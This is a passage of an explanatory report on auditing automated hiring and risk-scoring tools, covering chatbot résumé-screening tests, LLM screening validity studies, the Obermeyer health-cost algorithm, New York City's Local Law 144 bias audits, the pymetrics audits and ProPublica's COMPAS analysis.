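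The second experiment tested competence. The researcher first submitted each nameless résumé for the other two jobs as well as its own. For the HR job, ChatGPT's fast model, GPT-4o, rated the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok 3 rated them 92, 92 and 89. Across all nine pairings, the match between résumé and job accounted for 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and none of the variation in Grok's.

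The next test used two résumés from a restaurant worker who wanted to be the finance director. Neither contained any relevant experience, but the second was full of financial terms and even claimed that the applicant had overheard talk of working capital while delivering food. Grok 3 rated the first résumé 15 and the second 92. Le Chat's slower model rated them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o gave both résumés 10 and described the second as a humorous imitation of financial language. None of the other versions rated the second résumé above 45.

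So Grok's even-handedness in the first experiment is weak evidence of fairness. But its ratings weren't random. It rated the plain restaurant résumé very low and, like the other 12 versions, distinguished between the strong, decent and weak résumés when each was considered for its own job. It seems to have relied on keywords, which is a poor way to screen applicants.

The figures for mismatches are also rougher than they look. The fraud résumé was deliberately weak even for the fraud job, so a chatbot that judged well would give that "match" a low rating and be scored lower for it. Le Chat's slower model rated matches 37 points higher than mismatches on average, yet whether the résumé matched the job accounted for only 7% of the variation in its ratings. With three main résumés and three rounds, the experiments can show that a chatbot may look neutral and judge badly, but not how common this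 is. The researcher recommended requiring tests of both functionality and bias, without insisting on an order.

### What newer tests add

Those chatbots are now old, and later work has used far more résumés and some stronger models. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, addressed the lack of ground truth by creating résumés whose relative quality was known. For each of 186 real job ads, they used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications, then to write a résumé that met exactly the required ones. Removing some required qualifications made a worse candidate, and adding some preferred ones made a better candidate.

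The test relies on two rules. If one applicant has every relevant qualification that another has, plus at least one more, a screener should rank the first applicant higher. If two applicants have the same relevant qualifications, it should rank them equally, whatever their names suggest about race or gender.

Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in 96% of the unequal pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It had helped write the résumés, though the team also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write them to limit any advantage from that. Larger and newer models generally did better, but many of the nine models scored below 95%, and they did worse when the two résumés were similar. They also did not reliably declare a tie when candidates were equally qualified, and some favored Black and women candidates for jobs such as software engineering.

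An outsider can run this test on any model that accepts queries, without hiring records or training data. Castleman and colleagues say a high score is necessary but not sufficient for validity in real use. Real applicants usually have different strengths, so the first rule often doesn't determine who is better. A résumé may also leave out much of what matters in the job.

A model can also choose well on average and still be erratic. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept a candidate's evidence of competence the same and changed its wording, structure or polish. Llama-3.1-8B had the best validity score of the six set-ups they tested, 0.781, but reversed 29.6% of its paired decisions when only the presentation changed. Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. These are small open models, well behind the best available, so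 the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems. But if rewording a résumé often changes a model's decision, a bias test can't treat a single changed decision after a change of name as proof of bias.

Bias has shifted from one generation of models to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. A 2024 model from the same company favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. That is progress on bias, but the pairs were designed to isolate the effect of race, so they can't show whether the 2026 model picks the stronger applicants.

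A newer model probably does better than its predecessors, given the trend that Castleman and colleagues found. But a model's general ability doesn't show that a product built on it works. The vendor writes the instructions, sets the cutoff and decides how to turn each résumé into text, and even a capable model will choose badly if the instructions describe the wrong candidate. An auditor therefore has to test the whole product on the job it is meant to do.

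### Error rates by group are already functionality tests

One objection to putting functionality first is that functionality and bias tests overlap. Calculating a tool's false negative rate for women is a functionality test on part of the population. Repeating it for every group provides the numbers needed for the overall error rate, so it makes little sense to require one test before the other.

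Castleman and colleagues take pairs of candidates in which the better one belongs to one group and the worse one to another, count how often the model fails to pick the better one, and then do the same with the groups reversed. The same decisions provide evidence about both validity and fairness.

Splitting the results by group can also reveal a functional failure that the overall figure hides. Suppose a tool correctly assesses 90% of 900 men and 50% of 100 women. Overall, it is correct for 860 of the 1,000 applicants, or 86%. An auditor who checked only that figure would approve the tool, even though it does no better than a coin toss for women.

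This objection holds for measures based on errors, but not for the impact ratio, which doesn't use outcomes. It also assumes that the auditor looks at the size of the error rates as well as the difference between them. The lottery's false negative rates are equal at 50%, and an auditor who reported only that they are equal would leave out that the tool rejects half of the good applicants.

### A bias study that exposed a functional failure

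A bias test sometimes finds a problem that the usual functionality test missed. The best-known example comes from US health care. Health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to score patients and help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

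*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data from a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had the scores, the input data and the patients' later health records. They also knew what the algorithm had been built to predict, which outside researchers rarely know.

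They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the same score, the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also did worse on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar. The team then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

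The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less on average, so accurate cost predictions underestimated how sick they were. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

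Predicting cost was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. The industry was testing functionality, but against an outcome that differed from the program's purpose.

To see how much this choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. They tested the models on the one-third of the data they had kept out of training. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

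| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost model was best at finding expensive patients but worst at finding sick ones. For a program meant to help people with complex health needs, that is a functional failure as well as a bias. Yet the overall loss in performance was not dramatic, and the researchers thought all three models predicted reasonably well. The choice of label made a much larger difference to who got into the top group, where the share of Black patients almost doubled from one label to another. Someone who looked only at overall performance might have accepted cost as the label.

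The team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing its analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the label to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess to 7,758, or by 84%. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested a method called AEquity on the same problem. It reports that data on 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, were enough to identify the label that minimized the bias.

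This case is strong evidence against always testing functionality before bias. An auditor who followed that order and accepted the industry's definition of functionality would probably have cleared the algorithm. But the researchers found the problem by comparing scores with patients' actual health, separately by race, rather than from selection rates alone. That comparison tested whether the scores measured what the program needed. If they had used only cost data, the algorithm would have looked both fair and accurate.

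Raji and colleagues recount a simpler example from face recognition. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default setting, to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots. The software falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of them people of color. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but it had described thresholds of 80% or 85% when promoting the product. The 28 false matches were a functional failure regardless of race, and the racial breakdown showed who would suffer most from such errors.

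### Systems that work can do more harm

A system can also become more dangerous by working well. If a hiring tool accurately predicted which applicants would become seriously ill or join a union, some employers would use it to reject them. Unreliable face recognition can lead to wrongful arrests, but a reliable version is far more useful to a government that wants to track protesters. Testing the functionality of such systems first could give the vendor a list of faults to fix and then a good test result to advertise.

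Raji and colleagues have a partial answer. They hold that a product that fails at its task shouldn't be on the market, and that one that succeeds must still have its drawbacks weighed against its benefits, so passing a functionality test is no defense against other complaints. This answer is enough for a sepsis alert or an ordinary résumé screener, where working better is usually an improvement, but not for a use that would be unacceptable at any level of accuracy. In those cases, people should decide whether they want the task done at all before anyone measures how well a machine does it.

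### Selection gaps appear before outcomes do

Testing functionality first can also delay the bias test, because an employer can calculate selection rates as soon as a tool has sorted the applications but may have to wait a year for performance ratings. If the tool advances men at twice the rate of women, it would be hard to justify making the women wait until an auditor has found out whether it works. A large gap among many applicants is also informative without evidence that the tool works. Because a lottery with 1,000 applicants almost never produces an impact ratio below 0.8, a ratio of 0.5 means that the tool is almost certainly responding to something that differs between men and women. In US discrimination law, too, evidence of the gap comes before the employer's evidence of validity.

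The objection is right when an auditor finds a gap between groups, but much weaker when the auditor finds none. A lottery would also produce equal selection rates. If outcomes are still a year away, the auditor can report equal rates, but should say in the same sentence that nobody yet knows whether the tool works.

Some evidence of functionality is also available quickly. Auditors can test a screener with mismatched résumés, keyword-stuffed résumés and pairs with a known better candidate, without anyone being hired. A screener that gives a restaurant worker 92 out of 100 for a finance director's job has clearly failed. These tests are good at exposing a bad tool, but a pass means only that the tool doesn't fail in obvious ways. An employer could get some further evidence by running the tool on the applications of people it hired two years ago and comparing the scores with their performance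 ratings, though this would leave out everyone the employer rejected.

### The part of the claim that survives

"Functionality first" is a poor schedule for an audit. An auditor who has outcome data should calculate error rates overall and by group from the same records, and one who has only selection rates should measure the gap between groups without waiting to test functionality. In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum similarly proposed judging systems on freedom from bias alongside reliability, accuracy and efficiency, and they did not rank these criteria.

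The claim still holds as a rule for interpreting results. Evidence of bias counts against a system whether or not anyone has shown that it works, but evidence of no bias counts little in its favor until someone has shown that it works by comparing its output with an outcome that fits its purpose. For the health care algorithm, that outcome was illness, and cost was a poor substitute. By this rule, an audit that reports only an impact ratio close to 1 gives an employer no reason to use the tool and applicants no reason to trust it.

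## What hiring bias audits check and leave out

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish impact ratios for the software that screens their job candidates. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. An audit can meet every requirement of this law without anyone checking whether the tool picks good candidates.

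### A Local Law 144 audit from start to finish

The employer first decides whether New York City's AI hiring law applies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude it doesn't need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues (2024) named "null compliance".

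If the law applies, the employer hires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. This auditor counts as independent under the law, but because the employer chooses and pays them, they are a contracted auditor rather than a third-party one. Some vendors also publish audits of their own tools.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set the rules for audit data in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. Auditors usually use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates, and may pool records from several employers and different jobs. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that isn't historical. For each candidate,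 the auditor needs the person's sex, race or ethnicity, and the tool's decision. The calculation doesn't require résumés, the model's weights or performance reviews.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Many tools give a score and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The impact ratio compares those shares. In this invented example, the employer interviews only the 20 highest-scoring candidates.

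| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 | |
| Above the median score | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Above the employer's cutoff | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The published ratio would be 0.92, even though men are three times as likely as women to get an interview. Gerchick and colleagues criticize the use of the median because employers set their own cutoffs, so the ratio can miss a gap like this.

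Finally, the employer posts a summary of the results on its website, including how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so the employer may keep using the tool whatever the result. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool, including which job qualifications and characteristics it assesses. This is the closest the law comes to addressing whether the tool works, but it does not require anyone to check that the tool measures those characteristics or that they matter in the job.

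### What the published audits contain

The city kept no public list of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for them. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so employers do sometimes publish unflattering results. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. An audit that compares many groups, some of them small, will produce some low ratios by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools were biased.

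Other audits could hardly have found bias. Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data, and in some cases the auditor had made up candidates' scores with a random-number function in Python. Such scores depend on neither the tool nor the candidate's demographic group, so with enough invented candidates they would make any tool look fair.

Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington about tools from the vendor HireVue had many identical figures and probably drew on the same analyses. The rules allow this kind of pooling, and an employer could even post an audit that includes none of its own candidates. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job for which the employer used the tool, which someone would need to know before testing whether the tool works.

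Most audits also lacked demographic data for some candidates. For example, suppose that a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and that 60 more women applied without stating their sex. The published impact ratio, which leaves these 60 out, would be 0.8. If the tool rejected all 60, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 160, or 25%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 100 ÷ 160, or 62.5%. The true impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.25.

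Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that reported how many candidates had missing data. In the worst case, where all of those candidates belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that these candidates had the same demographic mix as the others. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the candidates with missing data the tool selected, but the law doesn't require this.

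Even so, some companies drew broad conclusions from the audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of candidates, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Auditors' trouble getting the data

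The auditors found the calculations easy but had trouble getting the data. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) draws on interviews that two research organizations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, conducted with auditors and other experts. Many employers had never recorded candidates' sex or ethnicity. Some told auditors that they couldn't be biased because they didn't collect such data. One company assumed that half of its candidates were women because about half of Americans are. Some auditors guessed sex and ethnicity from names, which the law prohibits.

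When the employer didn't have enough records, the auditor had to ask the vendor, which was sometimes just as hard. One interviewee said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Employers also had a reason not to publish the findings. Another interviewee, with experience at a vendor, said everybody was scared to publish a ratio below 0.8 because it was "basically grounds for a lawsuit".

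These auditors had a contract with the employer and legal backing, and they asked only for data on who applied and what the tool decided. Performance reviews would probably be harder to get, since they are more sensitive and employers measure performance differently.

### Enforcement up to 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, DLA Piper reports. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

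In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts Local Law 144 audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. By their account, DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance but accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

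The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described the Comptroller's audit as one of three developments for employers to watch. Another was an Illinois law, in effect since January 2026, that prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions.

The 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and public posting. If DCWP fixed all of them, the public would have more audits and more reliable impact ratios, but still no evidence that the tools work.

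### An audit with access to the source code

Auditors with more access to a system don't necessarily test whether it works. In summer 2020, researchers at Northeastern University examined the source code of pymetrics, a start-up that screens candidates through online games. The games are supposed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Some of a client's current employees play them, and pymetrics trains a model to find applicants who play in a similar way.

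The company pymetrics claimed to deploy only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues tested that claim in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The company gave them its source code, internal documents, materials from seven client projects and the full data for one of them. It funded the audit through a grant to their university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings. The contract allowed the auditors to publish bad results as long as they first gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems.

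They investigated five questions:

- Did the code calculate impact ratios correctly? It did, for all seven groups that pymetrics said it checked.
- Did the models use race or sex as an input? They did not. The company used demographic data only to test finished models.
- Could a dishonest client trick the system into producing a biased model? The auditors tried to do so with manipulated employee data, such as a group with too many White men, and failed each time.
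- Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? The software didn't prevent it, but a data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second one had to review it. The auditors considered this reasonable protection.
- Did the way pymetrics filled in missing game data distort the bias test? Black players had more missing data, and the company's method was the least accurate of seven that the auditors compared. But the choice of method made no substantive difference to whether the model passed the four-fifths rule.

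The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. They said they had not investigated whether the games measure human abilities or whether those abilities matter for job performance. As computer scientists, they considered those questions beyond their expertise.

Their report gives an AUC of 0.72 for one client's model. The training data consisted of employees the client chose and a random sample of other people who had played the games, so the AUC appears to measure how well the model could tell those two groups apart rather than how well it predicts job performance. A model could separate the groups well by detecting something the employees share that is unrelated to being good at the job.

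### Four million applications and no performance data

A later study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), used records of pymetrics models' decisions about real applicants. The records covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers obtained them through an agreement between their university and pymetrics. The company had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could remove confidential information but not veto the findings. The researchers couldn't share the data and had to delete it when the agreement ended, which makes their results hard for others to check.

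Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers also examined each position separately, because the federal guidelines apply job by job. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. By that standard, 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of the applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%.

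Combining data from different positions can hide such gaps completely. A tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still select men and women at equal rates overall. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example calculation for Local Law 144 seems to combine data in this way.

These findings are compatible with the Northeastern audit. Wilson and colleagues checked pymetrics' pre-deployment tests, which used a sample of past players of its games, but did not examine its yearly tests of deployed models. A model can pass on that sample and still have an adverse impact on the people who apply for a particular job. To detect this, an auditor needs records from actual use, which source code can't replace.

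The study also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. Some of these people may have applied for jobs that didn't suit them, if the models predict job performance well; if not, the models may have repeated the same arbitrary judgment across employers. The researchers had no measure of job performance, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

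### Why US law puts adverse impact first

Bommasani and colleagues didn't need performance data to show adverse impact, and someone suing an employer doesn't need it either. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination, but an employer may use a worthless test that doesn't discriminate. Validity becomes a legal question when the test screens out one group at a higher rate than another.

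The Supreme Court established this approach in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for certain jobs, which excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. The Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to performance in those jobs. In 1991, Congress wrote into Title VII what each side must prove, and in what order. The worker first shows that a practice has an adverse impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less adverse impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

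This order makes sense because workers can sometimes obtain selection rates, while the employer is likely to have the performance records needed for a validity study. It also gives employers a reason to study validity before anyone sues. Local Law 144 uses the measure from the first stage but has no second stage, so it doesn't require an employer that publishes a low ratio to justify the tool.

Executive Order 14281 (2025) told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the EEOC has since made plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines. If federal agencies stop pursuing adverse impact, they will also lose their usual reason to demand evidence of validity from private employers. Workers who sue on their own will need to get the selection data themselves.

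### Examining the assumption behind a tool

An auditor without performance data can still ask why anyone would expect the tool to work. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes a matrix for this, with seven elements that the auditor fills in from sales material, interviews, historical research and, where possible, the system itself. The first element is the tool's name, and the table shows the other six for pymetrics and for Codility, which tests programmers. The entries are the researchers' own reading of public information.

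| Element | Question | pymetrics | Codility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Where in the hiring process does the tool operate? | Screening | Screening |
| Goal | What is it supposed to assess? | Ability | Skill |
| Data | What information does it use? | Game scores of applicants and workers | Coding exercises |
| Function | How does it use that information? | Screens people by how they play | Screens people by test performance |
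| Assumption | Why should this help an employer? | Gameplay predicts success in the job | Performance on a coding test predicts job skills |
| Roots | Where does the assumption come from? | Eugenics, through the idea that tests can reveal innate ability | Vocational testing, through the idea that test scores predict ability |

The assumption row contains the claim the Northeastern auditors left out of their scope. Codility's assumption is easier to believe, because a coding test resembles part of a programmer's work. The matrix is most useful when an assumption is implausible from the start. Sloane and colleagues give the example of software that judges candidates' trustworthiness from their faces in a video interview. Scientists have largely failed to validate such methods, so equal selection rates for men and women would be no reason to use the software. An auditor could reach that conclusion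 without running it. The matrix can also suggest tests, such as checking whether a supposedly stable personality score really is stable.

The last row is weaker evidence, because an idea's history, ugly or respectable, doesn't determine whether a test based on it predicts performance. Sloane and colleagues intend the matrix as a basis for validity testing, and they say its effectiveness still needs study. To test the assumption about gameplay, an auditor would have to compare people's game scores with how well they later did the job. The company told the Northeastern auditors that it studied the job performance of the people its clients hired, but neither the auditors nor Bommasani and colleagues examined those results.

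## Why an auditor cannot rebuild the model

The Northeastern auditors had pymetrics' source code and the full data from one client project, so they could probably have retrained something close to that client's model. Third-party auditors almost never get that much access. If the non-profit in the earlier example tried to rebuild the résumé screener, it would lack something at every step of the training pipeline.

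### The missing ingredients, in order

Rebuilding starts with the raw data, here the résumés of past applicants. Résumés contain personal information and may belong to the vendor's clients, so the vendor may not be free to share them. The text used to train a large language model is also hard to collect again. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gather web pages with their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers find or choose pages, as Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. Web pages also change and disappear, so a crawler that visited the same addresses today would collect different text. Researchers can also lose data they have obtained, as Bommasani and colleagues did when their agreement with pymetrics ended and they had to delete their records of four million applications.

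The non-profit would also need to know whether the vendor used recruiters' decisions or supervisors' ratings as the training labels, and exactly how it turned those into numbers. A wrong guess can matter a great deal. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label of their health care model, the share of Black patients in the top risk group almost doubled.

Then someone cleans the data, for example by deleting duplicates and deciding what to do with a résumé that has no dates. The developers of Idaho's Medicaid formula threw out two-thirds of their records at this step. Orr describes dataset creation as a series of ad hoc decisions that the documentation later presents as a neat sequence. If so, even the vendor may not have a complete list of what it did.

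The training code runs under settings such as the learning rate, which determines how much the program changes the weights after each batch of examples. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI system, so companies guard it closely. Many programs also start from random weights and shuffle the examples. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and no one can repeat them unless the seed was saved.

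The auditor also needs computing power. An ordinary computer can train a simple résumé screener, but training a large language model takes a data center. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Today's leading models have probably cost more. A non-profit auditor couldn't afford that even if the company gave it every file.

Vendors also update their models. The version that rejected someone two years ago may have been replaced and deleted, and a copy of today's model would be poor evidence of how that version worked.

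Finally, the model is only part of the system. The employer sets the cutoff, and recruiters may overrule the score. If the screener uses a language model, someone also wrote the instructions (the prompt) that describe a good candidate. Some of these details belong to the employer, so the vendor could not hand them over.

A court or regulator with the right powers could force a company to reveal its code, settings, labels and cutoff. But it could not recover a deleted dataset, an unsaved seed or a cleaning decision that nobody wrote down, and the auditor would still have to pay for the computing. For an old, simple formula, though, secrecy can be almost the only obstacle to rebuilding it, as it was with COMPAS.

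### What ProPublica had on COMPAS

Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, made COMPAS, the courts' tool for predicting reoffending. COMPAS calculates a set of scores from 1 to 10 using a 137-item questionnaire, filled in from interviews and criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Before ProPublica published its 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, Northpointe gave the reporters the basics of the formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

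The reporters therefore worked from public records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, added jail and prison records, and matched everything by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in 3.75%.

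ProPublica's reporters could test whether COMPAS worked without having its weights or the defendants' questionnaire answers. They found that the 1-to-10 score ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 66% of the time. Northpointe's own study had found 68%, and by the rule of thumb it quoted, anything from 60% to 70% suggests low to moderate accuracy. Only 20% of the people COMPAS rated a medium or high risk for violent crime committed one within two years.

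The reporters could also compare errors by race. The table covers the general risk score, with medium and high scores grouped as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

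ProPublica emphasized the top two rows. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the finding of bias and pointed to predictive parity, which concerns the bottom row. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because the two kinds of equality cannot both hold when one group reoffends more often than the other.

In ProPublica's sample, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, with a precision of 60% in both. Out of 1,000 Black defendants, 510 reoffend and the tool catches 306 of them. At 60% precision, it also wrongly flags 204 of the 490 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 42%. Out of 1,000 White defendants, it catches 234 of 390 reoffenders and wrongly flags 156 of the other 610, a rate of 26%. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*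 (2019) reported a data mistake that left too many reoffenders in the sample, so the true reoffending rates were lower, but the tool's false positive rates would still differ as long as the two groups' reoffending rates did.

Knowing the formula would not have settled this part of the dispute, which was about which errors matter most. The public data also pointed to a gap between men and women that got much less attention. Rodà calculates in *The COMPAS case* that 65% of the men scored as higher risk reoffended, compared with 52% of the women. Northpointe had a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

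### The attempt to reconstruct the formula

ProPublica also made a claim that did depend on how COMPAS calculates its scores. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the current charge and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score. Any adjustment like this relies on assumptions about how the other factors affect the score. ProPublica grouped ages into under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

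Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula and check those assumptions. They started from an equation in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. For the violence score, it reads:

score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocation and education + w × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight, probably different for each term, and the guide doesn't give the values. The last three terms are subscales, which the software calculates from several questionnaire items using rules that the guide also leaves out. The general score uses two other subscales. Rudin and colleagues added probation records to ProPublica's data and counted how many of the underlying items they had.

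| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| History of noncompliance | Violence | 3 of 5 |
| History of violence | Violence | 8 of 9 |
| Vocation and education | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |

The researchers had 15 of the 40 items and no data on work, education or drug use. This ruled out the obvious approach of training a model to predict COMPAS scores from the available data. If young defendants are more often unemployed, for example, such a model would attribute some of the effect of unemployment to age.

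The researchers looked at the lowest scores at each age. According to the guide, only the two age terms can reduce a score, and everything else can only add to it. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone with nothing to add, such as a person with a job, no drug problem and no arrests before the current one. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the effect of age alone. The researchers could check that condition for criminal history but not for work or drugs.

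The edge was bent, but it would have been straight if the guide's equation were exact. In an earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) estimate that each extra year of age lowers the general score, before its conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, by 0.056 points up to the age of 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. By that estimate, being 45 rather than 25 lowers the score by about 0.8 points, but ProPublica put both ages in its middle band and treated them as the same. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so ProPublica could have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

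The researchers then subtracted the age effect and trained models to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. The best model's typical error was 0.520 points without race and 0.506 with it. The researchers concluded that race need not play any part in COMPAS scores beyond its links with age and criminal records.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. If two equally large groups differed by 0.24 points at the same age and with the same record, adding group membership to the model would reduce its error by about that much. A young defendant's score falls by roughly 0.24 points in four years. More importantly, criminal history didn't explain the rest of the score well either. Rudin and colleagues suggested that their records could contain errors, that they might have counted crimes differently from the sheriff's office, that the software might calculate scores inconsistently,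 or that the missing questionnaire items might matter a lot. Those items include how hard a defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage. If such answers strongly affect the scores, COMPAS could disadvantage Black defendants without using race, and the available data can't rule that out.

### Northpointe's reply and the people it left out

Two Northpointe representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the guide's equation was a "clearly informal" description and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this reply as a sign that the real formula may treat age as they had guessed. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin, Wang and Coker had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the pattern for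 criminal history became somewhat clearer, but they still had no data on work, education or drugs.

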